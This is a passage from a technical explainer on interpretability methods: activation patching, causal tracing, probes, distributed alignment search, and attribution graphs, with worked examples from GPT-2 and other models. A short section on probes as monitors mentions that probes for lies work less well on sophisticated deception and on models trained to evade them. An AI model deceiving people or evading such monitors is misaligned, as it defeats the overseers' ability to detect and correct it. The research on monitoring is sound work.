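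The invented France example needs two more numbers to show all three effects. The score is again the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the component is one MLP's output at the country's name.

| Prompt | MLP output from the France run | MLP output from the Italy run |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | 6 | −1 |
| "The capital of Italy is" | 2 | −5 |

The total effect of changing the country is 6 − (−5) = 11. The indirect effect through the MLP is 6 − (−1) = 7, and the direct effect, which reaches the answer by other routes, is 6 − 2 = 4. The indirect effect is 64% of the total, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the MLP carries 64% of the effect.

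That percentage makes sense here only because the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, which they do because exchanging the MLP output moves the score by 7 on either prompt. If the 2 in the table were −4, the direct effect would be 10, and the two effects would add up to 17, while the total effect would still be 11. Vig and colleagues show that the two effects add up to the total when the mediator makes the same difference under both prompts. Linear models always meet this condition, but a transformer may not.

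### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in a study of gender bias in GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models that were large for 2020 but are tiny now. One set of prompts combined 17 templates with 169 professions, as in "The nurse said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. They then replaced the profession with a word of definite gender. After "The man said that", the model gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined each effect as a proportional change, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 93.

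To find the neurons responsible, the researchers kept the word "nurse" and gave selected neurons at that position the values they take for "man". In GPT-2 small, replacing the top 4% of neurons had as much effect as replacing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it. Replacing the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to changing the word in the prompt, so this result is not very surprising.

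The experiment on attention heads is more informative. Its prompts were sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the possible continuations were "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediators were the attention weights from the pronoun back to the rest of the sentence. In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the ten matched the full effect partly because heads that work in the opposite direction were left out.

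Vig and colleagues also concluded that neurons act in synergy. In GPT-2 small, the effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, while replacing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Much of this gap could come from measuring effects with a ratio of two token probabilities. That ratio is the exponential of the difference between the tokens' logits, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the logit difference by 0.047 without interacting, each one alone would raise the ratio by about 4.8%, and these separate effects would add up to 4.8, but together the neurons would multiply the ratio by 110. The results for attention heads fit this explanation. Their separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect, and the total effect on those prompts averaged only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, small enough for ratios to behave almost like sums. But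 Vig and colleagues report that their results held under several other measures, so the ratio may not account for the whole gap.

Mueller and colleagues credit this study with popularising the search for the components behind a behaviour. Its use of single neurons as the unit of analysis has held up less well, because a search over neurons can miss a feature that lies along some other direction, or divide its effect into small effects across many neurons.

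### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known use of the method is a study of factual recall, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Meng, Bau and colleagues studied which internal states matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their procedure, causal tracing, uses three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store every activation.
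2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings. The model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they start from the same noisy embeddings but put one clean activation back, at one position and one layer. Everything after that point runs on as usual.

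If $P[o]$, $P_*[o]$ and $P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}[o]$ are the probabilities of the correct answer $o$ in the three runs, then

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

They applied this to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, which the paper reports as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation raised that probability most at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is expected, because the model's prediction is computed from those activations. At the second, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15.

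A residual-stream activation contains what all the earlier layers have added, so restoring it at layer 15 also restores their work. The peak there therefore doesn't mean that layer 15 does anything special. A plausible explanation for the peak is that in the first layers, the vector at the last token holds little beyond that token, so restoring it brings back only a piece of the name. By the middle layers, attention has gathered the rest of the name and the MLPs have added to it. By the last layers, restoring the vector comes too late, because attention at later positions has already read the noisy version.

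Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They then restored an activation in one layer while holding the MLP outputs of later layers at that token at their corrupted values. This removed most of the benefit of restoring activations in the lowest layers but barely changed it for higher layers. Blocking attention in the same way produced no such pattern. The answer therefore depends on something that the middle MLPs compute from the subject.

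From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This is the "look up, then move" algorithm from the France example. The traces are consistent with it, but like the swap in that example, they don't show whether the restored MLP outputs bring back "Seattle" or just a clearer representation of "Space Needle".

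Traces of GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked similar, and for a while this result was the standard picture of where models store facts. (Whether it also identifies the right weights to edit is a separate question that belongs in the discussion of weight editing.) Later tests have made the picture less clear, because the peak depends on several choices in the experiment.

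### Noise or a matched prompt

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the test on GPT-2 XL but corrupted prompts by swapping the subject instead of adding noise. They built 145 pairs of prompts whose subjects have the same length in tokens, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Restoring five neighbouring MLPs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to see with the matched prompts. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

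Their explanation is that noise produces inputs unlike anything in training and so disrupts parts of the model unrelated to the missing fact. The evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In the last step, a few attention heads copy the name they attend to. On ordinary prompts, these heads give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the correct answer becomes "John", and the heads switch to that name. With noise on the second "John", they divide their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

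That split alone would not show that anything had broken, because a working model could also produce it when it cannot identify the repeated name. Stronger evidence came when Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that direct the name-copying heads' attention. With the matched prompt, this brought back the whole preference for "Mary" over "John", but with noise it brought back only about half, so other damage was evidently still reaching the name-copying heads.

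For factual recall, a simpler possibility is also that the taller peak under noise partly reflects real processing of a more general kind. Noise on "Eiffel Tower" removes the information that it is a landmark, or a name at all, as well as which landmark it is. Replacing it with "Colosseum" changes only which landmark it is, so there is less for any component to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the general point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between the two finds components that handle the difference between Merkel and Biden, but it cannot find those that establish that the answer should be a country, since they do the same thing in both runs. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results from noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, matched prompts gave the sharper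 peak. They still recommend matched prompts wherever the tokens can be made to line up.

The same reasoning applies to ablation, which replaces an activation with zero or an average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching because an ablated component may matter to the answer for any reason, such as keeping track of the text's language, whereas a matched pair of prompts holds most of these reasons constant. The experimenter chooses which ones by choosing the pair. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching with an Italian translation shows where it keeps track of the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" shows what determines which fact about the landmark it recalls.

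### Restoring or removing

Causal tracing starts from a damaged run and puts clean activations back. A researcher can also start from the clean run and put damaged activations in. The literature calls these denoising and noising, even when no noise is involved. The natural indirect effect, as defined above, measures removal. The effect of restoring is

$$m(b, z_a) - m(b, z_b) = \mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{NDE}$$

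so restoring and removing give the same number exactly when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In the invented table, both give 7. They can also disagree completely, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how.

Suppose a model outputs "Paris" only if components A and B both have their clean values, as can happen when one attention head depends on the output of another. Removing either component destroys the answer, but restoring only one in a damaged run does nothing, because the other is still damaged. Now suppose either component is enough, as when a model has backup components that can take over. Restoring either one brings back the whole answer, but removing only one has no effect, so a researcher who only removes components one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

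Their invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows a further asymmetry. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, removal identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while restoration identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean output already reflects the effects of the head and the embeddings, so nothing upstream needs restoring.

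Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Meng and colleagues only restored activations, so their peak marks a place from which the model can recover the fact, but doesn't show that the model would lose the fact without it. Zhang and Nanda also restored activations and list removal as future work.

### Probability or logit difference

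The choice of score also affects the result. Probability rises roughly exponentially with the logit while an answer is unlikely and levels off once the answer is nearly certain. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference between the right and wrong answers better reflects how a transformer works, because the components' contributions to it add up, apart from the effects of normalisation. It also cancels out effects that raise both answers' logits equally, such as those of a head that makes every name more likely.

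For facts, the choice changes where patching locates the effect. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at every position and divided the summed effects at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token had the larger total effect.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

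Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject's name with noise and measured the effect on the probability of the answer. If they had used the same noise but measured logits, the middle of the name would have looked more important than its end. The claim that models recall facts at the *last* token of the subject therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's matched runs, the corrupted model gave that name a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and their threshold for an unusual effect was almost that large. Using probability, they detected only one of the two heads. When they replaced all the names with random ones, the starting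 probability fell to 0.0005 and they detected neither. Using the logit difference, they detected both heads in both cases.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model will therefore lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately and computing several scores for every experiment, which takes little extra computation once the model has run. They are wary of scores that only record whether the top answer changed. If ten components contribute equally, such a score may show an effect for only one of them, the one that happens to change the top answer.

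### One layer or several

The 6.6-point figure for MLPs comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. Meng and colleagues say in an appendix that restoring a single MLP output generally had a negligible effect, which they take to mean that the information builds up over several layers.

Zhang and Nanda tested this by restoring each MLP separately and adding up the effects of neighbouring layers. In the original setting, which used noise to corrupt the input and probability as the score, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Some of the excess could arise because the probability scale is nonlinear, but most other combinations of score and corruption also showed an excess of at least 20%. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or a run of clean outputs may keep corrupted information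 from re-entering at the layers in between, which would raise the peak without any joint computation.

When a window of layers is patched, a peak in the plot reflects the effect of the whole window. It is easy to misread as the effect of one layer because the plot shows it as a single point at the window's centre. Zhang and Nanda suggest patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are too small to see.

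The tests support a fairly modest version of the 2022 result. In GPT-2 XL, MLPs at the subject carry part of the effect of changing the subject, and under some settings those in the middle layers carry more of it. Different ways of measuring the effect give different results for how concentrated it is and at which token. These tests covered models of up to about 6 billion parameters.

### What a positive result supports

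A patching result supports a mediation claim only for the conditions tested. In the invented example, the claim is that 7 points of change in the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" pass through this MLP's output when "Italy" replaces "France" in this sentence. The experiment didn't test a broader claim such as "this MLP stores capitals". The MLP might contribute nothing if the question were worded differently, or it might respond to any change of country, whatever the question.

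The list of important components can depend even on which word in a sentence researchers change. In the John and Mary task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three main name-copying heads when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with narrow changes to learn what each component responds to, then using a broad range of prompts to check a proposed circuit as a whole.

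A large indirect effect also doesn't show how a component's effect reaches the output. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B amplifies A's signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them because it changes only what one chosen component receives from another. This takes many more runs because there are far more pairs than components, so on large models researchers often use gradient-based approximations to decide which pairs to test.

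Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, applied patching to a practical problem in software engineering, which is that comments and function names sometimes contradict the code they describe. The researchers wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions: one whose description matched the code, one with a changed description (for instance, "odd" instead of "even") and one with a changed line of code. Every change kept the number of tokens the same, so that activations from one version would fit into another. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then predicted what each function would return and wrote unit tests for it.

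Conflicts between the description and the code made all four models less accurate, and the models often followed the misleading description. The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary software, because the researchers kept only pairs that caused a conflict for at least one of the models. To find out where the conflict takes effect, they patched the residual stream between agreeing and conflicting versions, in both directions, at every layer and position. The answer shifted when they patched the changed words or code in early layers, a few tokens between those and the end of the prompt in middle layers, and the end of the prompt in late layers.

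The first and last of these stages would appear in almost any such experiment, because the difference between the runs has to start at the changed token and reach the final position, which produces the answer. The middle stage is the main finding, because nothing in the architecture requires the signal to pass through only a few intermediate tokens. It doesn't show how the models weigh a comment against the code, or whether those tokens hold the expected output, a judgement about which source to trust, or just a copy of the changed word. Abdelsalam and colleagues present the result as a way to narrow the search for later work on paths and circuits, which seems the right use for it.

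## Testing whether encoded information is used: probes and interventions on subspaces

Patching a whole activation can show that something in it affects the answer, but not what. To find out, researchers have to isolate one piece of information in the activation and test whether the model uses it. They usually start with a probe.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher takes sentences whose words people have already tagged as nouns, verbs and so on, runs the model on them, and saves the activation $h$ at each word from one layer. A linear probe is a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$:

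$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the correct tags get high probability, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences left out of training.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained such probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer picked the right part-of-speech tag from 45 options 97.2% of the time. The probe could be this accurate even if ELMo had not learned the parts of speech, because many words nearly always have the same tag, and a probe that can identify a word can memorise its tag.

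To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag every time the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might always get tag 17. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help a probe predict the tags in this control task. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

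| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so the larger probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably help.

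Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

If they are right, accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a probe based on prompting, which scored 74.48% on random tags. That score made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot gets a worse score, so researchers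 don't need to tune its size by hand.

A control task also has to preserve the shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main experiments beat their controls. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

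A suitable control for the France prompt would be to assign each country a random city and train a second probe to predict that city. If the second probe did as well as the probe for real capitals on new wordings of the question, the original result would show only that the activation identifies the country.

### Probes as monitors

Sometimes it is enough to show that a model encodes information. A company that wants to flag harmful requests needs a signal that reliably accompanies them, whether or not the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes probes for harmful content and for false statements. Probes that detect lies are reasonably accurate, but they work less well on sophisticated deception and on models trained to evade them, where the correlation that the probe learned may no longer hold.

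Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve deception, and a probe catches 95 of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag about 10,000 honest conversations. This problem would not show up on a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, so accuracy on such a test is weak evidence that the monitor is usable.

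### Removing a property

To find out whether the model uses what a probe reads, a researcher can delete it. Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2021, called amnesic probing. If a probe reads a two-way property along direction $w$, the edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The researcher then trains a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe still works, the researcher removes its direction too, and repeats the process until linear probes do no better than guessing. The model then finishes its run on the edited activations. Removing any directions can do some damage, so the researcher compares this run with one that had the same number of random directions removed.

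If the model does much worse than in the random comparison, it relied on something in the deleted directions. This may not be the property the probe was trained to detect, because the edit also removes anything that correlated with that property in the probe's training data. Mueller and colleagues mention the same risk for probes generally, and think it is partly why researchers turned to causal methods.

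If deleting one direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still use the property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". One reason is that a model can store the same information along several directions. Amnesic probing repeats the deletion to address this, but a non-linear encoding could survive every round.

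### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Deleting information can show that a model depends on it without showing how the model uses it. An interchange intervention tests a more detailed hypothesis, that the model implements a particular algorithm with named intermediate variables.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use two-digit addition as an example. The algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a variable called "carry" to 1 if their sum is more than 9 and to 0 otherwise, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source:

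| Input | Carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base: 27 + 64 | 1 | 91 |
| Source: 18 + 11 | 0 | 29 |
| Base with the source's carry | 0 | 81 |

If the model has a carry variable and the researcher has found it, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the model answer 81. This is a strict test because neither sum equals 81. Copying the whole activation at the last position late in the network would instead give 29.

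The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm with the same swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{\text{network}}^{(n)} = y_{\text{algorithm}}^{(n)}\,\big]$$

If the network matches the algorithm on 85 of 100 swaps, its IIA is 85%. The choice of pairs affects what that number means. When the base and source have the same carry, the correct answer after the swap is the original one, so an intervention that does nothing still counts as a match. With random pairs and carries split evenly between 0 and 1, that intervention scores 50%.

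The same approach works for facts. Suppose the base prompt is "The language of France is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is". Swapping a variable that holds the country should produce "Italian", whereas swapping one that holds only the retrieved capital would more likely produce "Rome" or have no useful effect.

### Distributed alignment search

When adding numbers, a model may spread the carry variable over thousands of neurons that also represent other information. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which directions in activation space to swap between runs.

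1. Write down the algorithm, and choose the variable to look for, a layer and position to search, and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Pick base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the correct answer after the swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate the two activations with the same matrix, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the base run continue.
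4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more likely. The network's weights don't change.
5. After training, measure IIA on pairs that played no part in it.

With $k = 1$, the swap uses a single direction $v$ of length one:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\, v$$

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defends the method with earlier results. In one, a small network was trained to decide whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The network computed each pair's equality separately, but no individual neurons held the results. In another, the method reached an IIA of about 85% on a simple reasoning task in the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those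 in training.

### Causal abstraction

These tests aim to meet a standard called causal abstraction, which requires a way to translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

This is a stricter requirement than giving the same answers. For example, a program that adds with a carry and one that looks up every two-digit sum in a table agree on every input, but only the first computes a carry that an intervention could swap.

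In constructive abstraction, the strictest common version, each variable has its own block of neurons. The blocks don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the blocks matter because two systems can agree under corresponding interventions without this showing where the lower-level one represents each variable. DAS relaxes the requirement for separate blocks of neurons by allowing blocks of coordinates in a transformed space. The transformation, called an alignment map, is a rotation in DAS. In practice, researchers also test only values that real inputs produce, because they can't try every possible intervention.

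A high IIA is therefore evidence for a claim about the model's mechanism. The evidence is stronger if the learned swap changes a variable the model already has than if it adds a new one.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can create a variable. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

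$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second is always zero, though it could otherwise affect the output.

Patching a value from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5, so the patch gets a perfect score even though $v$ leaves out the third unit, the only one the network uses. This happens because the patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit and adds part of it to the dormant second unit.

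Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. To complete the sentence with the right name, the model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP at layer 8 and another in the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's hidden activation have no effect on its output, so they could also test each direction after removing its disconnected part.

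| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A fall of 100% makes the two names equally likely.) Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output in a normal run, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. The illusion also appeared in factual recall.

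Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because the same test would also label the toy network's third unit an illusion, though everyone agrees that this unit carries the signal. Removing the unit's disconnected part cuts the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

Their calculation, though, doesn't rescale the shortened vector to length one, as is normally done when patching along a direction. With that correction, the output is 5 again. But the corrected test also gives 5 for Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction, so it can't distinguish the two directions in a network this simple. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions' roles. They argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components.

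Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the search found nothing, because the intervention flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of them right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component that shares a signal with others can matter even if changing it alone rarely flips the answer.

The low flip rate makes the MLP result a poor example of a successful alignment, but it doesn't explain why patching one direction in the MLP has a large effect when patching the whole MLP doesn't move the output the intended way. This is a fact about the network's latent structure, as Wu and colleagues would say, but a claim about how the model normally completes the sentence needs a pathway that is active in normal runs. Comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the whole component is an easy way to catch the problem.

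### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to expose the variable. Models may encode some information non-linearly, which is a reason to allow more flexible alignment maps. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, essentially any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it.

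The proof needs a few further assumptions, chiefly that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. If every activation identifies its input, an unrestricted map can identify the base and source inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply an activation that produces it. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

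Sutter, Minder and colleagues learned such maps using reversible neural networks, and reached 100% IIA on a version of the John and Mary task in untrained language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps followed the model's ability more closely.

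Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers. In the small network that compares pairs, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, which suggests that the equalities are no longer available there in a simple form. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

However, the maps' IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names, countries or numbers is therefore more informative than testing on new pairs of familiar ones. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to choose the restriction without already knowing how the model encodes the variable. Researchers had the same argument about the size of probes and never settled it.

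### Spurious variables from linear maps

Linear maps can also mislead. In the addition example from Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a linear map gets the right answers for the wrong reason.

An intervention on one coordinate of an invertible linear map has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction it reads and $w$ the direction it writes. A rotation forces the two to be the same. A general linear map requires only that $r \cdot w = 1$, so $r$ can point mostly along a direction that separates the inputs, while $w$ points along an unrelated direction that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that rotations can produce one as well, under stricter conditions.

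They showed how odd such a feature can be by training a map on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, yet swapping "woman" for "man" in the mapped space shifted the model's prediction between "are" and "is".

The carry is a more worrying case because it is a reasonable hypothesis about how a model adds. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations alone fail to find a carry variable. Adding a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates produced a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved prompts to points all over this two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten when prompts moved along the other. In a comparison with subject-verb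 agreement, each prompt already lay in the region that produced the verb form matching its subject.

They also deleted the two-dimensional space from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the space for addition, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. It also doesn't rule out a real carry variable somewhere else.

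The same method could also link the direction that separates sums with a carry to changes in the answer other than ten. A real carry into the tens column adds ten, so a map that can make it add a different amount is supplying part of the algorithm itself. This suggests a control task for alignment maps, similar to Hewitt and Liang's for probes. Researchers could train the same kind of map on an algorithm the model is very unlikely to use and check whether its IIA is just as high.

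## Tracing one output token back through the model's features

An attribution graph maps which features were active as a model produced one output token from one prompt, and how much each feature contributed to the others. Researchers can make one without first guessing which variables the model uses, such as a carry variable in arithmetic. They use the graph to form a hypothesis, then test it by intervening on the model.

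Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), extending an algorithm from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They developed the method mainly on an 18-layer research model. A companion paper published the same day, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

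### Replacing the MLPs with features

The MLPs are the main obstacle to measuring how much one feature contributes to another. Each neuron adds up many inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, so there is no simple way to divide its output among them. A sparse autoencoder breaks up an activation but not the computation that produced it, so it doesn't solve this problem. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a long list of features that are mostly inactive. It therefore replaces the MLP's computation, and its only nonlinear step is the one that sets how active each feature is.

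The simplest design trains a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a_\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y_\ell$ are

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell\big), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a_{\ell'}$$

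JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the squared error in the predicted outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

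Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter and easier to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph merges them into features at layer 1, but the model may pass the information along step by step. The cross-layer graph also hides that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other in the per-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if these features reinforce each other in the model too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism.

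### Building the graph

A trained transcoder works for any prompt, but researchers have to build a new graph for each prompt they study.

1. **Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs.** The result is a replacement model, in which errors at one layer affect the input to the next. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is not the match rate on ordinary text.

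2. **Freeze attention and normalisation.** The researchers run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns and the scaling factors from its normalisation steps. They then treat these numbers as constants.

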